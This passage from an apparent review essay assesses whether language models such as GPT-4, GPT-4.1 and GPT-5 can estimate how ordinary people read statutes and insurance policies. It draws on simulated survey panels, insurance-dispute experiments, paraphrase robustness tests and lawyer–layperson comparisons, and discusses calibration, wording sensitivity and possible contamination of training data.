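A model could also match Tobia's results without having seen the individual answers. Kruse averages the group estimates to get one rate per object, and Tobia had published those rates. If a model had learned that about two-thirds of people call a bicycle a vehicle, it could give each group an estimate slightly above or below that figure, and the average would be nearly right. The same worry extends well beyond Tobia's study, because *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) and other favourable accounts of simulated surveys rely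 largely on existing human data. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked models to recite published survey tables. The models declined, but Doudkin points out that they might still start from a remembered figure and adjust it.

A researcher can avoid the problem by recording the predictions before any human answers exist. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, using an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. On 8 July 2026, before the survey began, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions, and they later compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents. Kruse, who has so far reported results only for "vehicle", could do the same with a legal term that nobody has surveyed.

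### Whether simulated respondents disagree as people do

In a growing number of studies, researchers give a model a demographic profile and ask it to answer questions as someone with that profile might. Most of the questions concern opinions and habits, so the results may not fully apply to the meanings of words. They are still the best evidence on how much simulated respondents disagree with one another, which is usually less than people do.

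Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from US opinion surveys, using profiles built from six traits. They ran 100 combinations of a profile and a question 50 times each at temperature 1. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57% of the combinations. Runs with the same profile seldom disagreed, although people of the same age, income and party may well do so.

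They then dropped the profiles and asked GPT-4o, once per question, what percentage of people would choose each option. This cut the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, from 0.46 to 0.22. On a yes-or-no question, 0.22 would be a gap of 22 percentage points between the predicted and actual yes-rates, so the better method was still far from accurate.

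Jang and colleagues trace the repetition to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. In one family of models, the average distance from a requested distribution rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its final stage. Engel and McAdams avoided GPT-4 because they feared that a more accurate model would hide minority answers. That fear seems justified when models answer as individuals, but much less so when they estimate percentages.

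These results support Kruse's decision to ask for percentages but cast doubt on whether he needed the profiles. Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, tested the need for profiles more directly. He gave models up to 500 profiles with four traits each and had them answer survey questions that allow more than one answer. In three surveys whose populations matched his profiles, he compared the results with those from a single question about the whole population.

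| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Each simulated respondent chooses options | 12.39 points |
| One question about the whole population, with no profiles | 6.27 points |
| Each simulated respondent gives a probability for every option, adjusted to the survey's limit on choices | 5.34 points |

The question without profiles beat the choosing respondents in all nine comparisons. The last method, which is the closest to Kruse's, had the lowest average error but beat the question without profiles in only four of the nine. Doudkin concludes that closely matching published totals does not show that a model has simulated individuals, because a model can match the totals without simulating anybody.

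The simulated respondents that chose answers also left out common experiences. About 22% of the real US respondents had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models, none of the simulated respondents had. A lawyer who used such a panel to look for a minority reading of a statute could wrongly conclude that nobody held it.

Asking for percentages does not entirely solve the problem with questions that divide people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets of human answers in *SimBench* and tested 45 models on them. They mostly asked instruction-tuned models to state a distribution, as Jang and colleagues did in their more successful method. A score of 100 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant the model did no better than dividing the answers equally among the options. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Instruction tuning improved performance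 on questions where people largely agreed but reduced it where they were divided, which is where courts most need help. However, scores rose with model size, so later models may do better.

### Differences between groups

Kruse's profiles can improve the predictions only if GPT-4o correctly estimates how groups differ. For example, it would have to estimate whether car owners are more likely than other people to call a canoe a vehicle. Kruse offers no human data on such differences. A correct overall average would not show that the group estimates are right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

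Bafna and colleagues provide the cleanest test of group estimates. They simulated each of 1,271 people who had taken the previous year's survey by giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and earlier answers to 258 questions. Kruse's profiles contain much less information. The table shows how well GPT-4.1 ranked the 22 new questions on several measures. It also shows how well two random halves of the human sample agreed, which indicates how reliable the human ranking was.

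| What the researchers ranked | GPT-4.1 and people | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

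GPT-4.1 predicted the differences between city and county residents about as well as the data allowed. It did not predict the political differences, but these were so small on questions about shops, windows and travel that the two halves of the human sample ranked them inconsistently. Noise in the human data does less to explain the poor result for variance, because the human ranking was reliable there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 among the simulated respondents and 0.10 among people. Bafna and colleagues set the temperature at 0.3, which probably narrowed the answers somewhat, but Jang and colleagues found heavy repetition even at temperature 1.

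Some predictions were also far off even though the rankings were good. GPT-4.1 predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, while the survey found 37.5%. The same error on a yes-or-no question about a statutory term would make a minority view look like the majority view.

The evidence is more encouraging when the model has detailed information about each person. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* describes a study that built 1,052 simulated respondents from interview transcripts. The simulated respondents predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as those people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, reports that simulated respondents gave more varied answers when they were built on earlier survey answers than when they were built on demographics alone.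 Kruse had no interviews or earlier answers from Tobia's participants, so his method is closer to the weaker simulations based on demographics.

Demographic profiles can also lead a model to stereotype. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a comparison in which models' answers on behalf of a group were closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what its members said. Stereotyping may matter less for "vehicle" than for political opinions, but it could matter for a regional word such as "toboggan" if a model exaggerated how many Southerners use it to mean a cap.

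### A prompt that users cannot change

Kruse has turned his procedure into a web interface, the Ordinary Meaning Bot, for judges and lawyers who cannot program. Users cannot edit the prompt or change settings such as temperature. He restricts them because interested parties could otherwise pick whatever prompt wording suits them, a risk Purushothama and colleagues also raise. A fixed prompt would remove the easiest way to do this, an improvement on the free chatbots Newsom used.

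Kruse also thinks the fixed settings and the large number of replies answer Gries's complaint that language models give different results each time. Averaging thousands of replies makes the result more stable, but it cannot correct an error that the model makes in every run, and the result may still change if OpenAI alters or withdraws the model. Kruse concedes that nobody can explain exactly how GPT-4o arrives at its estimates, which he considers a problem for legitimacy because judges exercise power when they interpret statutes. He replies that courts should compare the tool with dictionaries, intuition and corpus searches, not with a perfect method. That is a fair standard, but the comparison requires measuring errors item by item for several words.

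Fixing the prompt does not remove discretion either. Pruss and Allen argue that using language models to find ordinary meaning highlights the discretionary decisions involved. The designer of a locked tool makes many of these decisions for every later case, including the choice of model, the seven phrases and the hint about careless participants. Making these decisions before a dispute is better than letting a party make them during one, provided that someone has tested them on more than one word.

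Some choices cannot be fixed in advance. Vehicle ownership is a sensible trait to include in a survey about vehicles, but it has no obvious bearing on "landscaping", so someone would have to choose other traits for that term. Kruse suggests giving the model extra documents for technical or historical meanings, and someone would have to select those too. The user must also describe the disputed object or activity. In *Snell*, the insurer's lawyer might have entered "installing a trampoline", and Snell's lawyer might have entered "digging a pit, adding a drain and building retaining walls for a trampoline".

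## Insurance disputes: 138 scenarios and fifteen models

Engel and McAdams and Kruse tested one noun on 25 objects. An insurance dispute such as *Snell* is harder because it requires applying a policy phrase to a chain of events. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, asked people about 138 such disputes, all invented. Purushothama and colleagues later gave the same disputes to fifteen language models, wording each question in nine ways. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its verdicts were far more one-sided than people's. On 133 of the 138 disputes, at least one rewording reversed its verdict.

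### How people read the policies

The disputes come in 46 sets of three. Each set has one policy and three versions of a story. In one set, Tom's home insurance covers wind damage, defined as damage from winds of at least 55 mph. In the first version, a wind of that speed damages his roof. In the second, Tom is working on the roof in the same wind when his phone rings, and he drops a heavy toolbox on the roof. In the third, the wind drives waves from a nearby lake into the house, and the waves damage the roof. Waldon and colleagues expected most people to say that the policy covers the first claim and not the second. They expected disagreement about the third, because damage "from" wind may or may not include damage by waves the wind raised. They adapted the policy wording from a large insurer's documents for consumers.

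Waldon and colleagues recruited 1,380 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person judged three disputes from different sets, one of each version. The researchers dropped 34 people who gave the unexpected answer to both of their supposedly clear cases, which left 1,346. They then dropped eight whose native language was not English, which left 1,338. This is probably why Purushothama and colleagues mention both totals. About 30 people judged each dispute, so a yes-rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 6 for Tobia's wheelchair.

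People could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide" when asked whether the policy covered the claim. They then estimated how many of 100 participants would agree with them, which was in effect a belief prompt for people. On the disputes meant to be controversial, they overestimated agreement by 15 points on average, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. Lawrence Solan and two colleagues had found the same bias in 2008 among laypeople and US judges, using only four insurance scenarios. In the new data, people's estimates rose by only about 0.19 points for every extra point of actual agreement.

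This matters in insurance law because, under a principle called *contra proferentem*, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted the contract, normally the insurer. A judge who overestimates how many people share her reading may treat an unclear term as clear, and rule against a policyholder who should have had the benefit of the doubt. Arguments for or against language models therefore have to compare them with a judge's unaided intuition, which is also a poor guide to how far people agree.

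The clear cases were less clear than Waldon and colleagues expected. When they thought the policy plainly covered the claim, 89% of answers were yes, but when they thought it plainly did not, only 72% were no. Participants may have sympathised with the policyholders. The researchers admit that they may also have misjudged some of their stories, since in a few sets all three versions received similar answers. If sympathy did play a part, the yes-rates in this survey reflect both how people read the policy and who they think should bear the loss. A model's interpretation of every word could then match people's while its yes-rates still differed from theirs.

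### A model that nearly always predicted eighty or ninety

Waldon and colleagues also tested whether text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, could predict the yes-rates. They asked it to fill a gap in a sentence estimating how many of 100 English speakers would consider the claim covered. The allowed answers were "none", the tens from "ten" to "ninety", and "everyone". Given no examples, the model's answer was "ninety" 64% of the time and "eighty" 34% of the time. Its predictions accounted for 19% of the variation in the human yes-rates (R² = 0.19).

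The researchers then added nine other disputes and their human yes-rates to the prompt. R² rose to 0.33, and the predictions became more varied, but "ninety" was still the most common. In one dispute, Cam is insured against damage caused by a storm. Lightning hits a power plant and cuts off the electricity, so Cam takes a candle to the attic to reset the circuit breaker, drops the candle, and burns down most of the roof. Only 3% of people thought the policy covered the fire, but even with the examples, the model's most frequent prediction for this dispute was "ninety".

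Purushothama and colleagues say that InstructGPT overpredicted consensus. More exactly, it overpredicted how many people would say yes. Nearly everyone said no about Cam's candle, but the model predicted that nearly everyone would say yes. The gain from examples is encouraging for researchers, but a court could use this method only if someone had already surveyed people about similar disputes.

### One dispute, nine questions

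Purushothama and colleagues instead used direct prompts and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two verdicts, "covered" and "not covered". Fourteen of their fifteen models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and the other was GPT-4. The open-weight models ranged from the small GPT-2 to versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Many of the models had gone through only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and most of the others had received little more than instruction tuning. The researchers chose them because Judge Newsom and others had based their argument on how much text models learn from. The experiment is therefore a better test of that argument than of the products a lawyer would use today.

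When asked "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", six of the fifteen models each gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes. Two small Llama models always answered "covered", and a medium-sized one always answered "not covered". Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. Most people favoured coverage in 84 of the disputes, so a model that always answered "covered" would match the majority 61% of the time.

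The other eight forms of the question reversed the order of the answers, added a negation, asked for agreement or disagreement with a statement, or offered two lettered options. The table shows how often each form produced a verdict against the majority of the same model's nine verdicts on that dispute. The percentages come from the researchers' counts over 2,070 dispute-model pairs.

| Question, shortened | Answer that means "covered" | Verdicts against the model's own majority |
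|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| A. Not covered, or B. covered? | B | 24% |
| A. Covered, or B. not covered? | A | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No | 61% |

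Measured by how often a model gave the same verdict on all nine questions, the models as a group were no more consistent than coin tosses. This happened in only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs. Coin tosses would have produced about eight, because nine tosses all match with probability 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 256.

Some of the inconsistency arises when a model favors certain answers regardless of the question. As the table's second column shows, a model that answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question and "A" to every lettered choice would reach the verdict "covered" on five forms and "not covered" on four, whatever the dispute. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, with one billion parameters, split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. It was also one of the models that said "covered" every time on the plain question. It probably failed both tests because its answers hardly depended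 on what the question said.

GPT-4 was much more consistent than the unanimity count suggests. It was unanimous on only five disputes, but on 125 of the 138 it gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine forms of the question. Random answers would agree that often on about 25 disputes. 18% of GPT-4's verdicts went against its own majority verdict on the same dispute, compared with 32% for the fifteen models together.

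Unanimity is also a strict standard because one confusing question is enough to break it. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, find it hard to say whether they disagree with the statement that John is not covered. In English, someone who answers "no" to the shorter negative question, "Is John not covered?", may mean that he isn't covered, but the researchers counted that answer as a verdict for coverage. Waldon and colleagues had asked people only one form of the question, so nobody knows how consistent people would be across all nine. Someone with a firm view of the dispute who slipped on one question in ten would give nine matching verdicts only 39% of the time.

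Human confusion cannot explain all the results in the table, however. Moving "covered" from option B to option A should not change anyone's mind about John's insurance, yet it raised the share of verdicts against the model's own majority from 24% to 39%. When Purushothama and colleagues left out the four question forms that most often produced such verdicts, the five remaining verdicts all matched in only 33% of cases. That is well above the 6% expected from coin flips, but still low for five versions of the same question.

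The instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave shares of "covered" verdicts that differed by 46 percentage points depending on whether it was asked if it agreed that the person was covered or that he was not. In their 2025 article, Waldon and colleagues had already obtained contrary answers by rewording Newsom's questions about landscaping and physical restraint, but they looked for wordings that would have that effect. Purushothama and colleagues fixed their nine forms in advance and applied them to every dispute, which gives a fairer estimate of how often the problem arises.

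### How closely GPT-4 followed the human answers

Purushothama and colleagues compared each model with people by fitting a straight line that predicts the share of people who said "covered" from the model's score, Δ. This score is the model's probability of "covered" minus its probability of "not covered". The table gives the results for six models, each on the form of the question that suited it best.

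| Model | "Covered" on the plain question, out of 138 | Same verdict on 8 or 9 forms, out of 138 | Best R² | Slope | Matches with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 68 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 75 | 19 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 69% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 34 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 67% |
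| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 131 | 19 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 60% |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 138 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.37 | 38% |

The more consistent models were not always more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked second to GPT-4 in the number of disputes on which at least eight verdicts matched, although it never answered "covered" to the plain question. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was far less consistent across forms of the question but matched people's answers to the plain question much more closely.

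The last column overstates how well all the models predict the majority's answer. Purushothama and colleagues set the cutoff at the Δ where the fitted line predicts that half of people will say "covered", rather than at zero, the natural choice. For GPT-4 that cutoff was −0.25. If GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability of 0.4 and "not covered" 0.6, Δ would be −0.2, and the researchers would count this as a prediction that most people favour coverage. They call the cutoff an "oracle" because setting it requires the human answers that the model is supposed to predict. GPT-4 still missed the majority in about 23 of the 138 disputes, compared with 54 for always guessing "covered".

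GPT-4 is thus clearly informative about how people read insurance policies, but Purushothama and colleagues argue that being wrong on one dispute in six defeats the purpose of such a tool. Whether they are right depends on what a court would otherwise use, and they did not test dictionaries or judges' intuitions on the same disputes. Martinez found a similar rate of agreement between GPT-4 and laypeople on words from real cases.

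### What a slope of 0.26 means

If the model's score matched people's answers perfectly, the slope would be 0.5. Each increase of 0.1 in Δ would then go with an increase of 5 percentage points in the share of people who said "covered". For GPT-4 the increase was only 2.6 points. The slope and the cutoff together determine the whole line:

human yes-rate ≈ 0.26Δ + 0.565.

The line predicts that about 83% of people would say the policy covered the claim when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered" (Δ = 1), and about 30% would say so when it put all its probability on "not covered". A perfect match would give 100% and 0%.

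GPT-4 was therefore overconfident, in the sense that anyone who reads its token probabilities as a forecast of how many people would agree will expect too much agreement. This error could decide a dispute about whether a policy is clear. A judge who saw a probability near zero for "covered" might conclude that no reasonable reader would expect cover, even though nearly a third of readers do, and *contra proferentem* exists partly to protect such readers.

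The flat slope has two causes. A regression slope equals the correlation between two measures multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. GPT-4's R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, so even if its scores had the spread that a perfect match requires, the slope would have been only 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.39. The slope fell further, to 0.26, because GPT-4's scores were about one and a half times as spread out as a perfect match requires. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore arises because GPT-4 ranked the disputes somewhat differently from people.

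A researcher could correct for the spread by using the fitted line to convert each score into an expected yes-rate. But the line applies only to one model and one form of question. The larger Llama model had a slope of 0.65, so its scores were too close together rather than too far apart, and a court that converted them with GPT-4's line would make them less accurate. The correction also would not improve R², because it leaves the order of the disputes unchanged.

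Sampling error in the survey explains little of the gap. Since 89% of people said yes to one third of the disputes and at most 28% did so for another third, the 138 yes-rates must have a standard deviation of at least about 25 points. Sampling error has a standard deviation of no more than about 9 points, so it would account for at most 13% of the variation. Predictions that matched the population's true yes-rates should therefore reach an R² above 0.85. GPT-4 reached only 0.60, and even after the fitted line is used to correct its predictions, its typical error on a single dispute would be at least 16 points.

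The small samples matter more when the researchers count only verdicts. If 55% of the population thought a policy covered a claim, a sample of 30 would show fewer than half saying yes nearly one time in four. So GPT-4 may have agreed with the majority of the population in a few of the close disputes counted as its misses.

### The leaking bathtub

Purushothama and colleagues illustrate GPT-4's errors with the example of Belinda, a sculptor whose policy covers "Escape of Water", defined as damage from a sudden and unforeseen flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. She fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint runs through the floor and damages the walls.

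Only 17% of people, about five out of 30, said the policy covered the damage. GPT-4's Δ was 0.85, which on the ideal line corresponds to a yes-rate of 92.5%, about 75 points too high. A Δ of −0.66 would have matched the human responses. The standard error for this dispute is about 7 points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

People probably answered as they did because paint is not water. Everything else in the story fits the policy, since the leak was sudden and the bathtub was inside the house. But Purushothama and colleagues gave the models an instruction that people had not seen. They told each model to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English" and then asked whether Belinda was covered. A bathtub is surely an internal source, so a model that took the word "just" literally could reasonably ignore the paint and answer yes. People were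 asked only whether the claim fell under "Escape of Water" as it appeared in the policy, a question that directed them to the whole definition.

The example is therefore weaker evidence of a different understanding of "water" than it first appears. GPT-4 may have overlooked that paint is not water, or it may have answered a narrower question than people did. The researchers could test these explanations by removing the instruction, changing "internal source" to "water", or showing people the instruction too. The questions for the other disputes include the same instruction, naming whichever phrase the researchers thought was at issue. Where people disagreed because of a different phrase, the comparison may understate how well GPT-4 reads policies.

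The survey data became public in 2023, so some of the models may have encountered them in training, which would make the match between the models' judgments and people's look better than it is. All the disputes are about insurance, and many involve a sympathetic policyholder, so the match might be better or worse for a criminal statute.

### GPT-5 and new human answers

GPT-4 and the open models in this experiment are old by the field's standards. In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Nathan Schneider gathered new human judgments on disputes based on the original ones. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with and without "reasoning", a mode in which the model works through a problem in text before it answers, and used fewer forms of the question than the earlier study. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but Purushothama and colleagues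 report that its correlation with human judgment was "still lacking".

If that result holds up, newer models have dealt with much of the first problem but not the second. In the terms of *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), GPT-5 seems to have narrowed the reliability gap more than the epistemic one. This isn't surprising, because working through a policy step by step should help a model notice that a question contains two negatives. But it may also lead the model to analyse the clause as a careful lawyer would, while many survey participants read it once and gave an impression. Similarly, Engel and McAdams found that GPT-3.5 matched people's answers less well after they asked it to define "vehicle" first.

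The new human answers gathered for the follow-up are also valuable because a model built before the researchers collected them could not have been trained on them, although it might have been trained on the stories.

Reasoning does not guarantee stable answers in every legal task. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave three commercial models summaries of 500 disputes and asked which side should win, repeating each prompt verbatim. One model gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, another to 43.0% and the third to 50.4%. If the models' instability had been independent, all three would have been unstable on about 11 or 12 questions, but they were on 24. A legal expert then compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them, so a judge who read only one answer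 would have had no reason to suspect that the same model might argue equally well for the other side.

These questions concerned the outcome of a whole case, including facts and legal rules, so the figures do not measure disagreement about ordinary meaning. They still show that some apparent sensitivity to wording could be variation that would occur even if the wording stayed the same. Purushothama and colleagues largely avoided this problem by reading token probabilities directly instead of sampling one answer to each form of the question.

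### Choi's two thousand paraphrases

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested rewording on a much larger scale. He was challenging David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who had proposed that courts use language models to interpret contracts and had tried the idea on contract disputes. They opened with the litigation after Hurricane Katrina, in which homeowners and insurers fought over whether "flood" included water from New Orleans' broken levees. Hoffman and Arbel argued that a model need not be perfect to be useful, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.

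In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Choi took five of their scenarios and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each, 10,000 in all. He then measured the probability a model assigned to one of two possible readings relative to the other. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that wording considerably affected the results across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output. This directly challenges Hoffman and Arbel's argument, because a lawyer who can generate thousands of paraphrases can also select the most favourable one.

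With 2,000 versions, Choi could measure the spread of a model's answers to one dispute much more precisely than Purushothama and colleagues could with nine forms, but five disputes are too few to show how common the problem is. Claude also reworded the facts in Choi's versions, not just the question, and sometimes the disputed term. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of these changes were substantial. If a paraphrase turned "flood" into "rising water", a different answer might be correct. Their nine forms kept the policy and the story unchanged, so a change of verdict is easier to count as an error.

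A model's probabilities can vary widely across paraphrases without changing its verdict. If the probability of one reading ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, a judge who wanted only a verdict would get the same one every time. If it ranged from 0.45 to 0.55, the spread would be much smaller but the verdict would often change. A wide spread still matters if the court wants to know what proportion of people share each reading, because 70% and 95% are very different answers.

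*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models agree across model families, settings and prompts, and that people disagree among themselves much more than models do. It presents the models' agreement as an advantage. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable. It also found that the models' answers varied less than people's, though the two tended to align.

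Agreement among models helps when a judge would otherwise get a different answer from every chatbot. But if 30% of ordinary readers think a policy covers a claim and every model's answer is no, the models' agreement hides the disagreement among readers that a court applying *contra proferentem* most needs to know about. *Generative Gap Filling* points out that users can measure a model's uncertainty, so lawyers and judges can choose when to be sceptical. GPT-4's scores on the insurance disputes only partly support this, because they often showed little uncertainty where people were divided.

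## Judges, lawyers and laypeople: whose answers do models resemble?

Researchers invented all the insurance disputes, and only laypeople judged them. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) asked lawyers and laypeople 180 yes-or-no questions drawn from decided US cases, and language models answered the same questions. Judges did not take part as a group, so the courts' rulings in the original cases stand in for their answers.

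In Tobia's survey, judges, law students and online participants mostly agreed about what counts as a vehicle, so it hardly mattered which group a model resembled. The group may matter more for the language of statutes and contracts. Purushothama and colleagues note that legal experts would be the wrong standard for ordinary meaning.

### Where lawyers and laypeople differ

In 1950, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that almost every canon of interpretation has an equally applicable opposite, so a judge can cite whichever suits. Martínez took seven of Llewellyn's pairs and found ten cases for each of the fourteen canons. Another forty cases depended on a dictionary, a precedent or the court's own reading. In one item, a law forbids people to let "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run at large on enclosed land, and the question is whether they may let a turkey do so.

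Each participant answered eight questions, so about 200 laypeople and 105 lawyers judged each item. A yes-rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points for the laypeople and 5 for the lawyers, compared with 9 in the insurance survey. But neither sample is quite typical. Most of the lawyers were volunteers who had replied to one of about 200,000 emails. Martínez also excluded anyone who failed either of two screening questions. One asked whether a ban on vehicles in the park allows large vehicles, and the other asked people to interpret a convoluted drink-driving law. The laypeople who passed may read legal text better than the public does.

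On average, 75% of laypeople and 77% of lawyers chose their group's majority reading, and the two majorities agreed on 146 of the 180 items. They differed most often over "may" and "shall". Where the court had treated "shall" as a command and "may" as permission, the average majority was 94% among lawyers and 83% among laypeople. Where the court had blurred that distinction, the two groups' majorities disagreed on six of the ten items.

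The courts' rulings matched the majority view of laypeople on 139 items and of lawyers on 143. Agreement was lowest in cases where a court had relied on the canon that narrows a general term at the end of a list. On average, only 39% of laypeople and 45% of lawyers agreed with those rulings.

### Two ways to judge a 78% match

Martínez tested seven OpenAI models on the text that participants had read. With a direct prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 140 of the 180 items (78%). On the 157 items with a clear lay majority, it agreed on 131 (83%). On the other 23, where laypeople were closely divided, it agreed on nine, which is no better than chance. These 23 are the open-textured cases, in which a court would most want help, but they are weak evidence of GPT-4's accuracy because a new sample of people might have produced different majorities.

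GPT-4 had 140 matches and the courts had 139, and Martínez found no significant difference between them. On this basis, the article concludes that models could usefully supplement the traditional tools but not replace them.

Purushothama and colleagues apply a stricter standard, treating agreement with lay readers as a necessary condition. They judged that GPT-4 failed it because the model disagreed with lay readers on one insurance dispute in six. By that standard, its misses on 40 of Martínez's items, more than one in five, would also disqualify it.

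The comparison with courts is limited because the courts had the whole statute or contract, the evidence and the parties' arguments, while GPT-4 and the survey participants read the same short extract. A court may therefore have had a good reason to reject the reading that most people gave the extract, so its departure from the survey is not necessarily the same kind of mistake as GPT-4's. GPT-4 also had the advantage of answering the exact survey question, and its score does not show how it would have done with the full case file. The 77% figure does not estimate how often courts in general agree with the public, because Martínez deliberately chose cases in which the judge had preferred one interpretive tool to another.

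A fixed standard makes sense if a court would treat the model's answer as decisive. If the model only supplements a judge's own reading, its error rate matters less than whether it errs in the same cases as the judge. If each matched the lay majority 78% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree in about 66% of cases, and their shared answer would match the majority in about 93% of those. If they tended to make the same mistakes, the model's agreement would add little. The totals of 139 and 140 fit either possibility.

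A model could also have reached the courts' score by remembering the rulings, since one that repeated every ruling would have matched the lay majority on 139 items. To check, Martínez asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to name the case behind each item. They usually could not, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as well on the items whose cases it failed to name. Simple recall is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a model may have learned how courts read a phrase without being able to name the case.

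### The missing minority

Martínez compared the spread of answers as well as the majorities, and the direct prompt reproduced the lay spread poorly. At temperature 1, the models gave the same answer to an item about 97% of the time, while the average lay majority was 75%. Even if every verdict had matched, the models' yes-rates would have differed from laypeople's by at least 22 percentage points on average. Tobia's participants were about as far off when they had only a dictionary definition.

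Raising the temperature didn't reproduce the spread of human answers. Martínez put each question to a model 100 times at each of nine temperatures from 0 to 2, and even at the highest setting it gave its usual answer in more than 95% of runs. Models estimated the human distribution far more accurately when Martínez asked them for probabilities instead of repeated verdicts. Their predictions improved further when the prompt included two to eighteen similar items with their human yes-rates. As with the insurance disputes, those yes-rates have to come from an earlier survey.

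Martínez also asked participants to predict how others would answer, so their predictions can be compared with the models' replies to a belief prompt. GPT-4 identified the lay majority in 74% of trials, compared with 63% for laypeople and 56% for lawyers, despite a $500 prize for the lawyer who predicted lay answers best. But 75% of lay answers were majority answers, so laypeople who always assumed that most others agreed with them would have been right 75% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4. Lawyers were better at predicting other lawyers. They identified the lawyers' majority in 73% of trials, compared with 70% for GPT-4o, the best model on that task.

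### Closer to lawyers or to laypeople

The table shows how often five models' own readings agreed with individual participants' answers. No model could agree with everyone, because the participants disagreed among themselves. A model that always chose the majority reading would have agreed with 74.7% of the lay answers and 77.3% of the lawyers' answers. The shortfall is how far each model fell below those percentages.

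| Model | Agreement with laypeople | Shortfall, points | Agreement with lawyers | Shortfall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 67.6% | 7.1 | 71.0% | 6.3 |
| o1 | 65.6% | 9.1 | 70.6% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 8.1 | 67.4% | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 8.1 | 67.2% | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 10.1 | 63.5% | 13.8 |

The two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, came closer to the ceiling for lawyers, while the other three came closer to the ceiling for laypeople. This fits the suspicion that models that reason step by step read a text more as lawyers do. The evidence is thin, because the differences are small and the majority of lawyers disagreed with the majority of laypeople on only 34 items. If the pattern is real, newer models could become better at legal analysis but worse as evidence of ordinary meaning.

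Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, compared models with both groups on a question about consent. Arbel, who had earlier proposed with Hoffman that courts use models to interpret contracts, repeated a 2020 survey by the legal scholars Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers. In the survey's scenario, a seller promises a consumer that there is no fee, but the fine print allows a $2.99 charge for every payment. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Arbel put the same questions to eight models from eight companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. In the main version, the model played a person in each run, based on a demographic profile, as in Kruse's simulation, and a short description of the person's character.

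All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent lower and fairness lowest. Laypeople and legal professionals had both given the same order, so it cannot show which group the models resemble. To find that out, Arbel measured the distance between each model's average ratings and those of each group,

√((c − c′)² + (f − f′)² + (e − e′)²),

where c, f and e are the model's ratings for consent, fairness and enforcement, and c′, f′ and e′ are the group's. Five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the professionals.

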